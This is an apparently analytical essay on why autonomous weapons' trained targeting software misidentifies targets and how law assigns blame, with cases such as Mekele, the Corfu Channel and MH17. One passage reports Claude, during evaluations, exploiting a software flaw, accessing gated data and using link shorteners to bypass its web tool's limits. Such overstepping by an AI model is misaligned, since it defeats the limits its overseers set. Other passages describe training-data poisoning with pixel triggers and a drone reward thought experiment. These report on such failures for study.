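- In a covariate shift, the images change but the right answers don't, so *p*(*x*) changes. For example, developers train a model on daytime pictures and an army uses it at night.
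- In a label shift, the mix of labels *p*(*y*) changes, for instance because a kind of vehicle turns up that was in none of the training images.
- In a concept shift, the images stay the same but the right answers change, so *p*(*y*|*x*) changes. A pickup truck that carried militiamen last year may carry a farmer's onions now.

A better camera may help at night, but it doesn't help with the pickup truck, because the truck looks the same as before even though the facts about it have changed.

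In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. The model had to name each vehicle's type, such as military truck or self-propelled gun. It was right for 81 percent of the vehicles in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third. The researchers link the difference to the quality of the footage. An army that had tried the same model only on the two easier videos would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy. The sample is small, though, and nobody had trained the model specially for this task.

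In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) asked whether software trained on civilian pictures was good enough for military use. The team included engineers from the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They ran eight families of freely available detection programs on 3,316 frames filmed at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, some in snow or rain. The footage had never been public, so none of the programs could have trained on it. The programs only had to find people and vehicles and did not have to distinguish a tank from a van.

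The best program achieved an average precision of nearly 30 percent. This measure penalises both missed objects and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The result is poor, though it doesn't mean that seven detections in ten were wrong. The researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial. Large arms makers have such images, but a team that builds cheap drones in a hurry may not. The developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly used virtual reality instead.

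### A network that recognised the ground

A network can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Training strengthens whatever separates the categories in the pictures, so if each type of tank stood on a different patch of field, the network can learn to tell the tanks apart by the field.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect on radar images from MSTAR, a public set of ten military vehicles that has long been researchers' main test of target recognition. Networks now identify about 99 percent of the vehicles in it correctly. Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on the frames alone. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

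Specialists have known about this weakness of MSTAR for about twenty years. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger set of radar images, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and argues that MSTAR's conditions are too ideal to show that the recognition problem is solved. Shaya found the same shortcut in the new set. With the vehicle removed from the images, a network still identified its type correctly 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

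Shaya then trained networks on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on pictures from a factory site, a city and woodland:

| What the network saw | Accuracy on new pictures of the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and a margin of ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so the background had been misleading the network. But accuracy was still only 30.8 percent, so most of the collapse has some other cause. The ground still visible around each vehicle may be part of it, since the square Shaya left visible was much larger than a typical vehicle.

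The angle at which the radar looks down also affects accuracy. With the same amount of training data, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

Another of Shaya's tests is more worrying for anyone who might resemble a target. Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types from both a low and a steep angle, and of ten other types from the low angle only. At the largest gap between the two angles, the network identified those ten types correctly from above 9 percent of the time and mistook 89.5 percent of their pictures for one of the 30 types it had seen from above. When it had seen none of the 40 types from above, it identified the ten correctly more often, 22.4 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to classify anything seen from that angle as one of the 30. If a drone's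 developers have pictures of enemy lorries from overhead but of ambulances only from the roadside, the drone could easily mistake an ambulance seen from overhead for a lorry.

These are one researcher's experiments on small, cropped radar pictures, and the network had to choose one of 40 names. A real weapon might have an "unknown" option. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with the angles in the training library and passing the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. A drone with no radio link couldn't do that, but its makers could still program it to hold fire.

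### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Developers train a network to reduce a penalty, and the penalty they choose may not match what the army wants. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for each missed target and 1 point for each wrong attack. If the chance that an object is a target is *p*, the average penalty is 10*p* for holding fire and 1 − *p* for attacking. Attacking has the lower penalty when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A network that learns this perfectly will fire at things that are probably not targets. If the two penalties were swapped, it would hold fire unless *p* was above about 91 percent.

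UNIDIR lists a wrong objective as one cause of machine learning accidents, and notes that a failed system may keep working, but very differently. The network in the example would not even seem different to its developers, because it would be achieving the best possible score.

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles and killed the operator who kept forbidding it to attack. This well-known example of a bad objective was a thought experiment. Losey and Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quote an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, who said that the service had not conducted any such simulation. The story illustrates how a carelessly designed reward could go wrong, but it is not evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

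General-purpose AI models have done something milder in reality. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. Claude was not broken, and in most cases it could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, according to a Korean developers' forum in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The forum adds that Anthropic thought clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During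 Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The comparison with weapons is limited, because Claude carries out tasks in many steps and can try another route when one is closed, whereas a network that scores objects in a camera's view cannot. The comparison would be closer if armies let models like Claude run whole missions. For now it shows only that a system can do what its developers never wanted because of how they trained it and what they left out of its instructions.

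### Decoys and altered data

An enemy can cause errors on purpose. An inflatable tank is meant to score highly as a target, and a drone that attacks it has recognised what its developers taught it to recognise. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the enemy put the decoy. The American directive on autonomous weapons, in the version that UNIDIR quotes, counts decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) as causes of failure.

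Tampering with the training data is harder to notice. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) demonstrates it on the MSTAR images. The researchers added speckle to the ground around each vehicle and varied it by vehicle type, leaving the vehicle untouched. In another version, they tied the vehicle type to a single pixel, chosen to blend in with the ground so that someone looking through the pictures would probably miss it. A network trained on such pictures can learn to identify vehicles by the speckle or the pixel.

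Sabotage of this kind comes closest to an ordinary malfunction, because somebody has changed the product without its makers' knowledge. But Shaya's network learned much the same error from pictures that nobody had tampered with.

### A fuze, a bug and a learned error

Armies are used to parts that fail at random and, by now, to software bugs. A learned targeting error has something in common with each:

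| | Fuze that fails at random | Software bug | Learned targeting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it depart from the specification? | Yes | Usually | Depends on what counts as the specification |
| Can investigators reproduce it? | Only as a failure rate | Yes, with the same inputs and settings | Yes, if they have the images |
| Does every copy share it? | No, unless a whole batch is bad | Yes, in the same version | Yes, in the same version |
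| Can engineers check a repair? | By testing a sample of new fuzes | By reading the new code and rerunning the failed case | Only by further tests, which can't cover everything |

A fuze's design drawing shows a striker hitting a detonator, so every dud departs from the design. A software bug is usually as clear a departure. Once investigators knew how the Patriot system at Dhahran kept time, they could calculate its clock error for any number of hours of operation.

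At least three things could count as the specification of a trained system: the written requirement, such as "attack enemy fuel lorries", the test score in the contract, and the set of labelled training images. Only the training images shaped the network directly. A drone that attacks a milk tanker has departed from the requirement, but it may still have met the contract, which allowed for some errors. It may also have behaved as it was trained to, if the images gave it no way to tell milk from fuel. An army that wants to blame the machine will cite the requirement, while a maker defending its product will cite the contract.

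The error is easy to reproduce in principle, because the same software will, for practical purposes, always give the same image the same score. If investigators have the drone's last images, they can run them through the software again. Otherwise, they have to stage a similar scene and hope it contains whatever the network reacted to.

Because every copy shares the error, it also keeps hitting the same kind of victim. An unexploded bomblet endangers whoever happens to find it, whereas a learned error endangers, on every flight, people who resemble the target in whatever respect the network relies on, such as the shape of their lorry or the colour of the road. That makes it worse than a random fault with the same overall rate, but also easier to learn from, since investigators who examine one strike well can warn everyone who uses that version.

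A learned error is most awkward when engineers have to check a repair. Traditionally, they go through a design part by part, asking how each part might fail and what would follow, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. Alblas and colleagues explain that engineers cannot do this fully for a trained vision model because the possible images are practically endless, so they can only test a limited number.

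Retraining can also damage something that worked. When Liezenga and colleagues trained their detection programs further on drone footage of Chinese cities, the programs got better at finding people and vehicles from the air but worse at finding them from the ground. Repairing ordinary software can cause damage too, as the Patriot's clock showed. But a programmer could have searched the Patriot's code for every place that needed the repair, whereas nobody can search a network for every place where it confuses milk with fuel.

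### A wedding on the road

In a hypothetical case, an army wants a drone to patrol a mountain road and attack convoys of armed vehicles. Its supplier collects 1,000 images, 500 of armed convoys and 500 of ordinary traffic. A mounted gun is visible in 300 of the armed-convoy images, while dust, distance or the camera angle hides it in the rest. But vehicles are driving in a close column in 490 of the armed-convoy images and in only 10 of the images of ordinary traffic.

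Compare two rules that a network might learn from these images:

- "Attack if a gun is visible" misses 200 armed convoys and gets 20 percent of the images wrong.
- "Attack if the vehicles are in a close column" misses 10 armed convoys, attacks 10 civilian columns and gets 2 percent wrong.

A real network combines many cues without using an explicit rule, but training reduces its errors, and here relying on the column helps do that. The supplier tests it on another 1,000 images from the same collection, with the same mix, and reports 98 percent accuracy, above the 95 percent the contract required. The army's reviewers approve it. The drone later fires on eleven cars and pickups driving to a wedding in a close column, though none of them has a gun on it.

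The requirement was for armed convoys, so the drone failed to meet it by striking an unarmed wedding convoy, even though it met the contract. The requirement should count as the specification because it states what the weapon is for. If the training images counted instead, a supplier could excuse any error by leaving out the relevant images. The strike was therefore a malfunction, and the army could truthfully call it one. It would be different if the army had knowingly accepted that one attack in twenty on this road would hit civilians, because the wedding strike would then be an outcome it had agreed to.

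Anyone who knew the region could have foreseen that civilians would drive along the road in columns, to weddings and funerals or to get away from fighting, even though nobody could have foreseen that the drone would attack this particular wedding. People have made the same mistake without a targeting network, as when the crew of an American drone struck a wedding procession in Yemen in December 2013.

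The supplier's own test also contained a warning. The system made about 20 errors, and 10 of them were attacks on ordinary traffic. All 10 were on civilian columns, and the system attacked every civilian column in the test. The test included so few of these columns that overall accuracy was still 98 percent, which hid the problem.

The strike resulted from the choices of those who selected the images, approved the weapon and launched it. The choice of images created the error, but no collection of images is complete. Armies test weapons to find what the developers missed, and the error did show up in this test's results. The human choice closest to the error is therefore the decision to accept the overall score without looking at what the wrong attacks had in common. The supplier's testers made that decision first, and the army's reviewers repeated it. Both were at least careless, and the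 supplier was worse than careless if it saw the ten columns and kept quiet.

The commander who launched the drone has less to answer for if the paperwork gave only the figure "98 percent". That changes if the manual included a warning against using the drone where civilians travel in columns, or if the commander knew that weddings were usually held on Fridays.

This reasoning risks hindsight bias. The ten columns are easy to spot because the example has only ten wrong attacks and one obvious pattern. A real test may produce thousands of errors, and the network may rely on something that no person would notice, like the ground in the MSTAR pictures. Alblas and colleagues are developing software that sorts a model's test pictures into groups with similar surroundings and describes each group in words, so that testers can see where the model fails. They write that their results do not yet justify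 leaving the job to software. But some checks already take little effort. Shaya needed only two extra training runs per setting to find out how much a network could do with only the background or only the vehicle. A maker who skips such an easy check will find it hard to argue that the error was undiscoverable.

### Technical error or mistake of fact?

Suppose an intelligence analyst uses the same network only for advice. The network labels the wedding an armed convoy, the analyst believes the label, and a pilot drops the bomb. This is a mistake of fact because a person holds a false belief about the target, whereas with the autonomous drone nobody had any belief about the wedding.

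Pacholska asks whether the law should classify wrong intelligence from an AI system as a mistake of fact or a technical error, or whether the two are legally the same. She leaves the question open and calls for more research.

The answer matters because lawyers have traditionally been more lenient with technical errors than with mistakes of fact, which have to pass Milanovic's test. If the drone's attack on the wedding counts as a technical error and the analyst's as a mistake of fact, an army could avoid questions about the care it took by removing the analyst, even though the same network would have made the same error about the same eleven vehicles.

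When a fin jams, the malfunction differs from a mistake of fact because the attackers identified the right target and the missile went somewhere else. In a learned targeting error, the weapon goes where it aims but aims at the wrong target, as happens in a mistake of fact. So the legal test here could also be whether people's belief about the weapon was reasonable. The reviewers' belief that it would attack only armed convoys was unreasonable, because they had test results that contradicted it.

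Pacholska warns against treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error, because states already abuse that excuse. Her example is the war in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition had its own body to investigate air strikes. United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that this body often blamed civilian deaths on technical error, but that the coalition did not appear to change its procedures. They said this in itself raised significant concerns about the coalition's commitment to the law. An air force that believed its equipment was at fault would presumably have tried to fix it or used it differently.

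### Does unpredictability break the link to people?

Some lawyers think that learned errors raise no new problem, at least for states. Pacholska, who traces a state's responsibility to the commander's decision, blames any difficulty on old gaps in humanitarian law. She adds that people misunderstand what it means for a weapon to "select" a target. Existing weapons select targets by comparing sensor data with a library of patterns that humans have defined, and they attack only targets in classes that humans have chosen.

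Wood and Rebera (2026) take unpredictability more seriously in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, though they also hold that machines only execute processes and don't decide anything. A trained system may be opaque to its users because they lack the skill or time to understand it, or opaque to everybody because nobody knows what its millions of numbers stand for. Users may then not know what kinds of mistake are possible. If they don't, they can't set limits to prevent those mistakes and may be unable to foresee some wrong attacks.

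Critics of autonomous weapons have based an argument about blame on this. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that the makers and users of a learning machine cannot fairly be held responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons, concluding that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. A few lawyers have gone further and denied that a state is responsible for a fully autonomous machine it does not directly control.

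Pacholska's side has the stronger argument on the main point, but her account of the library is too reassuring. It fits older systems, whose patterns engineers chose themselves. With a trained network, people name the class and supply examples, and training produces the pattern. MSTAR's users thought they were teaching networks to recognise a T-72, but much of the information the networks could use came from the ground around it. The commander still decides to launch, but knows less about what he or she is launching than an artillery officer does.

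The critics are right that nobody foresaw the wedding, but their argument works only if a person must foresee the particular error to answer for it. People often answer for dangers whose details they could not predict. The owner of a vicious dog, for example, can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that using an opaque system may itself be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to something dangerous. Users who then say "we could not have known what it would do" are admitting that they launched a weapon whose behavior they could not predict.

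This reply does not cover every case. A supplier might collect examples of every sort of civilian column, test the drone on that same road, examine each error and still miss something. The people involved would then be no more to blame than a crew whose missile had a hidden crack. The critics describe that case accurately, but they tend to write as if every learned error were like it.

Wood and Rebera propose relying on the judgment, character and trained intuition of the people who use opaque systems, since no rule book can cover every situation. That would have helped in the mountains, where an officer who knew the valley might have thought of weddings without being told to, and kept the drone on the ground that Friday. But intuition about a weapon comes from using it, and Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain such systems every few weeks or months, faster than anyone can fully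 review them. An officer who has spent a winter learning what one version tends to get wrong may be badly mistaken about the next.

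## Who has to prove what went wrong?

In the wedding example, the supplier and the army have the test results that show who was careless, but the victims' families don't. Real disputes over malfunctions are usually as unequal, because the side that claims a malfunction has the weapon's records, the unused weapons and the people who launched it. Courts faced this problem long before weapons had computers, and one tribunal has ruled on bombs that a computer may have released in the wrong place.

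### Two bombing runs over Mekele

On 5 June 1998, early in the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, four Eritrean jets flew one after another to Mekele, a town in northern Ethiopia. Eritrea was attacking the airport, which lay about seven kilometres from the Ayder neighbourhood on the other side of town. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission, the tribunal for the two countries' war claims, set out what it could establish about that day in its *Partial Award* (2004).

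The first pilot had no bombs and strafed the airport at about 2:45 p.m. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway at 3:30. The third dropped two cluster bombs over the Ayder School and the surrounding houses at 5:00. Ethiopia said a fourth jet bombed the same neighbourhood at about 6:00. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians killed, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

The jets' pilots reportedly lined up a target in a cockpit display and pressed a switch, and a computer then dropped the bombs at the right moment to hit it. Eritrea said that it had set the third jet's computer for anti-aircraft guns at least four kilometres from Ayder, and the fourth's for the airport. It said both pilots had reported hitting their targets. It admitted that the third jet had bombed Ayder by accident but denied that the fourth had bombed it.

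The commission rejected the denial. One witness had seen the first bombing and been injured in the second, and video, hospital records and a Reuters report from the same day supported the testimony. So two of the three bombing runs had hit the same neighbourhood, an hour apart. Ethiopia argued that two such errors were so unlikely that Eritrea must have meant to bomb civilians.

The commission was not convinced. Eritrea had few aircraft and strong reason to use them against the airport, because Ethiopia's stronger air force could fly from there to Eritrea's airport in 20 to 25 minutes. Eritrea also had little to gain from starting a practice of bombing towns. The commission acknowledged the "long odds" but suggested several ways the errors could have happened. Inexperienced crews might have loaded the same wrong data into both computers. The third pilot might have released the bombs early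 to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke they left. The commission could not determine which explanation was true.

The commission held Eritrea liable anyway, under the rule on precautions in attack. It accepted the choice of target, the choice of weapon and the use of beginners, since Eritrea had hardly any experienced pilots. But two of the three bombing runs had missed so badly that it saw "a lack of essential care", and it also objected to what Eritrea did afterwards. Colonel Abraham, the deputy commander of the Eritrean air force, had heard the early news reports. He questioned the third pilot, who had been on his first mission, but not the fourth, and he did not have either pilot's aircraft or its computer inspected. The commission received no evidence that Eritrea had changed its training, and Eritrea refused to identify the pilots.

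Eritrea had, or could have obtained, all the information that could have explained the bombing. The commission therefore drew an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party that withholds evidence only it could supply. It concluded that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions and was liable for the deaths, injuries and damage from both sorties.

### Liability without a cause

The commission never learned whether either computer had malfunctioned, and it did not need to know. Eritrea could have supported a claim of malfunction only with an inspection, which it had not carried out. Israel's claim of an unexplained "technical error" at the Nuseirat water point would probably do little to persuade such a tribunal.

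A claimant still has to prove its case when a tribunal draws an adverse inference against the other side. The commission required "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that lawyers place between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", and it warned that both governments would win fewer claims than they expected. In the same award, it dismissed Ethiopia's claims about Eritrean shelling in the border district of Irob, although Eritrea had offered little evidence in reply. Ethiopia had not shown whether the gunners aimed at civilians, fired indiscriminately or were fighting local militia. But at Mekele, Ethiopia had proved the times, the places and the second bombing before the commission considered Eritrea's silence, so the inference only reinforced conclusions that the commission had already begun to reach.

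Part of the reasoning depends on the numbers at Mekele, where two of three bombing runs hit the wrong part of town. With that many misses, somebody was very likely careless. But if an army launches 3,000 drones and two hit the wrong place, you can tell almost nothing from the result alone about how careful the army was. A tribunal would have to rely on the other half of the reasoning, about what the army did next and what it withheld.

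The commission's adverse inference also went no further than carelessness. It had good reason to stop there, since missing evidence can't show which of several bad explanations is true. But this means a state still gains by withholding evidence of something worse than carelessness. If one of the pilots would have testified that he had orders to bomb Ayder, Eritrea's best option was to withhold his testimony, because the commission then found a lack of precautions instead of a deliberate attack on civilians.

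### What Britain could not prove about the Corfu Channel

The commission based its adverse inference on the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines that its destroyers struck. The court held that because a state's exclusive control of its territory often leaves the victim without direct proof, the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

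Albania had watched the channel closely, and its coastal guns had fired on British cruisers there five months before the explosions. Naval experts whom the court sent to the coast also found that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so close to the shore. From this evidence the court inferred, with no room for reasonable doubt, that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

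The judgment helps victims less than later lawyers sometimes suggest. The court said that control of the waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. When Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it. The court also held that the British navy violated Albanian sovereignty when it swept the channel after the explosions and recovered mines as evidence.

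A government usually controls its targeting software even more tightly than Albania controlled the Corfu Channel. Britain could at least sweep for mines and ask experts what a lookout would see from the cliffs. Nobody outside an army can tell from the crater which version of a neural network a drone was running, or what score it gave a parked bus. The argument for relying on inferences is therefore stronger for such weapons, but the victim still needs a series of known facts to infer from.

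### Two airliners

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on 9 July 2025, eleven years after a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine. Russia had denied any part in the attack and at different times blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and a Ukrainian missile battery. The court found that the missile was launched from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, and that whoever launched it fired at the aircraft deliberately, probably mistaking it for a military one. The court held Russia responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists, so it did not have to decide who fired. It found that Russia had violated the right to life, partly because it saw no sign of measures to identify targets accurately.

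This court formally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts inferences as proof if they are strong, clear and consistent with each other. It also expects a state to explain events that only its own authorities know about. Russia had stopped taking part in the case, and the court's rules allow judges to draw conclusions from that. The mistake did not help Russia, for much the same reason that the unexplained computers did not help Eritrea.

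The Dutch criminal court that convicted three men of murder over the same missile in 2022 acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov, because it did not find enough proof that he had contributed to the launch. A criminal court needs proof of what each defendant did, but a state can be responsible even if no one identifies the crew.

The European court's approach would suit cases about autonomous weapons, but few of the countries that build these weapons are under the court's jurisdiction. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the families of the three people killed at Zaporizhzhia in 2026 cannot sue Russia there. The United States, Israel, Iran and China never joined the convention.

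Iran changed its explanation for the loss of another airliner several times. On 8 January 2020 its Revolutionary Guards fired missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Its officials at first blamed a technical fault in the aircraft and denied that a missile had hit it. Three days later, the armed forces admitted shooting it down through "human error". A senior commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

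In July 2020 Iran's civil aviation authority gave a fuller account. The crew had moved their missile system without realigning it, so every direction on the operator's display was about 107 degrees off. A plane climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator's message to headquarters never got through, and he fired without permission. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten people and gave the heaviest sentence to the commander of the missile system.

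The government first blamed a fault in the aircraft, then human error, and then human error combined with a misaligned radar. The last explanation may well be true, since a misaligned radar can produce exactly this error. The misalignment isn't a malfunction, because somebody was supposed to align the radar. But a government that blamed the victims' aircraft for three days can hardly expect other states to trust its next account.

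Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran, and neither has reached the question of why the missiles were fired. The first is before the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft. Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025 (International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020*, 2025), and the four states replied that May. The second is before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The council accepted the case in March 2025, but Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice and the proceedings stopped, according to *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the victims' families in PS752 Justice. The four states answered the appeal on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial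 against Iran*, 2026).

Iran's plea of error would have different effects in the two cases. The Montreal Convention covers people who "unlawfully and intentionally" destroy an aircraft, so an honest belief that the target was a cruise missile could help Iran, though it would not excuse a poor investigation. The rule in the ICAO case, Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and doesn't mention intent.

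Iran also led the official crash investigation, as the country where an aircraft comes down normally does, so it was examining the conduct of its own armed forces. In March 2026, after six years of lobbying by the families, ICAO adopted a rule on conflicts of interest in crash investigations, according to PS752 Justice. The rule takes effect in November 2028. No comparable rule applies when a drone destroys a school or a filling station.

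### Who loses when nobody knows

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence remains unclear. A plea of malfunction often leaves it unclear, so the choice of forum can matter more than the plea itself:

| Forum | Who has to prove the case | How sure the decision-makers must be | Effect of pleading a malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim between states | The state that complains | Clear and convincing evidence at Mekele; more for the gravest accusations | May defeat a claim of intent, but invites questions about precautions |
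| Human rights court | The applicant, but the state must explain what only it knows | Beyond reasonable doubt, which consistent inferences can satisfy | Carries little weight without records and a proper investigation |
| Criminal trial | The prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt, for each defendant | Leads to acquittal if it raises a reasonable doubt about what the accused knew |
| Military inquiry | Nobody in particular | Often "more likely than not" | Can become the official finding if no outsider tests it |

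Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that an air force skipped a check it could easily have made. A military inquiry that decides on what is more likely than not should find that the air force skipped the check. A tribunal that requires clear and convincing evidence would probably reject the claim, and a criminal court would have to acquit. Judges avoid such percentages, but the example shows how three honest bodies can reach different results on the same evidence.

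Even in a claim between states, the burden of proof can depend on the defence. If a state denies the breach, for example by blaming a jammed fin, the claimant has to prove the breach, but a state that pleads force majeure has to prove that excuse itself. Lawyers for a state with poor records will choose to deny the breach.

In a criminal trial, the burden of proof stays with the prosecutor. The Rome Statute bars the International Criminal Court from shifting it to the defendant or treating the defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. So an adverse inference like the one at Mekele could help establish a state's liability but not a colonel's guilt. This is fair, since the colonel may have no power to release the army's files.

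The American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that a state that deploys an AI system should have to prove that it acted reasonably. Under her approach, the owner of the underwater drones that sink two passing warships would have to produce its training data, test results and weapons review, or lose the case. This goes further than the Corfu Channel judgment, which let the victim rely on inferences but still required it to prove its case.

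Her proposal has a working precedent in airline law. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline that wants to limit what it pays for a passenger's death must prove that it was not negligent. In 2024 an Ontario court held that Ukraine International Airlines had failed to prove this about Flight 752, because it had not properly assessed the danger of taking off from Tehran that morning. It was fair to make the airline explain its decision because it had the records.

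Governments would object that a weapon's records are far more sensitive than an airline's. A navy that proves how carefully it tested its drones also shows its enemies what the drones can't recognise. A tribunal can hear secret evidence in private, but few states would trust one with the details of a weapon in current use. An honest state might also lose because the explosion destroyed the evidence it needed. These are good reasons for a tribunal to take care over the kind of proof it demands, but not for leaving the burden with the victims, who have even less chance of obtaining the records. Deeks's rule is the better starting point for autonomous weapons, as long as the state may rely on evidence it created before the attack, such as tests and approvals, and doesn't have to prove exactly what happened in the last second.

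### When two weapons share one mistake

Ethiopia's argument about odds would be much weaker for two weapons that run the same software. Suppose a type of weapon attacks the wrong target 1 percent of the time. If two of them err independently, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). If they share a flawed model and meet the same kind of scene, the second will nearly always repeat the first one's error, so both will be wrong about once in 100.

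Imagine that two drones hit the same school. Before considering the strikes, a judge thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the army meant to attack it. A deliberate attack would hit the school both times. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Chance that the second drone errs if the first has | How often both err by accident | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
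| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 17% |
| 100% (same flaw, same scene) | 1 in 100 | 9% |

After only one hit, the chance of intent would have been 9 percent in every row. The second hit makes a weak suspicion of intent strong if the drones' errors are independent, but adds nothing to it if the drones fully share the flaw.

A second wrong hit adds a great deal to the case for a defect. Two wrong hits are a hundred times as likely if the drones share a flaw as if they err independently. An army that answers a charge of intent by blaming shared software is therefore admitting that every other drone running it may fail the same way. It then has to say when it learned of the flaw. If both drones were already in the air, nobody could have learned from the first strike. If they flew a week apart, the second strike looks like a failure to take precautions, which was the breach at Mekele.

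The commission's reasoning holds up well here because its innocent explanations linked the two errors through shared data or the first jet's smoke. Such a link also explains why both jets hit the same neighbourhood. If stray bombs had been equally likely to fall on any of 50 neighbourhoods, independent errors would have sent both jets' bombs to the same one only once in 500,000 cases.

But the commission could only guess at the link, whereas a state that blames a shared flaw in trained software can often demonstrate it by rerunning the software on similar images. The difference between 91 and 9 percent in the table depends entirely on whether the drones shared a flaw, and the army is usually the only party that can show this. If it refuses to run the test or release the result, a tribunal has no reason to assume that they did.

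The result also depends on how likely the judge thought a deliberate attack was before considering the hits. If the judge had started at one chance in ten, because the army was openly attacking buildings of that kind, two hits would make a deliberate attack about 92 percent likely even with a fully shared flaw. Russia was announcing strikes on filling stations in the summer of 2026, so blaming shared software would help it little if two of its drones hit the same station.

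### The records of a strike

To reconstruct an attack by an autonomous weapon, investigators need several kinds of record, which different people hold:

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with its training and test data | Whether the error was learned, and whether testers had already seen it | The maker and the army's purchasing office |
| Images and other sensor data from the approach | What the software had to work with | The weapon itself, or a ground station if there was a radio link |
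| Scores and confidence threshold | Whether the software chose the target, and by what margin | The weapon; the planned threshold is also in the mission file |
| Route, search area and list of target types | What people told the weapon to attack | The unit that launched it |
| Operator actions and messages | Who knew what, and whether anyone could have stopped the attack | The unit and its headquarters |
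| Reports of earlier failures | Whether the danger was known | The army and the maker |

Engineers can replay the decision if they have the model version, the images and the threshold. Suppose a drone hits a milk tanker because its software scored the tanker at 0.91 for "fuel lorry" and the threshold was 0.9. If the mission file shows that an officer lowered the threshold from 0.95 the night before, the network's error is only part of the explanation. Without the file, the army could truthfully report a learned error and leave out the officer's change.

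The replay fails if any of the three is missing. The images are the most fragile, because they may be lost with the drone. The model version is easier to keep, but developers may overwrite it when they retrain the system. At Zaporizhzhia, the best evidence ended up with the other side, in the unencrypted computers of drones that had not exploded. Encrypting them would have been a sensible protection against an enemy, but it would have left Ukraine's investigators with almost nothing.

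If the images burned, a state can fairly say that it is not withholding them, but at Mekele the commission also counted information that Eritrea "could have obtained". A government that sends out weapons without keeping a copy of the software and settings has chosen not to have evidence it could have kept at almost no expense. It is harder to demand a recorder that survives the blast, because the recorder adds weight to a cheap drone and may end up in enemy hands.

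### How armies investigate themselves

Records help establish what went wrong only if someone examines them. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial, but this does not require them to explain every civilian death. Human rights law goes further where it applies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Germany's investigation of a 2009 air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz. A German colonel had ordered the strike, which killed many civilians. The court held that Germany had to investigate effectively even though the strike took place in Afghanistan, and found that Germany had done so. German prosecutors had dropped the case because the colonel believed that only insurgents were around the tankers.

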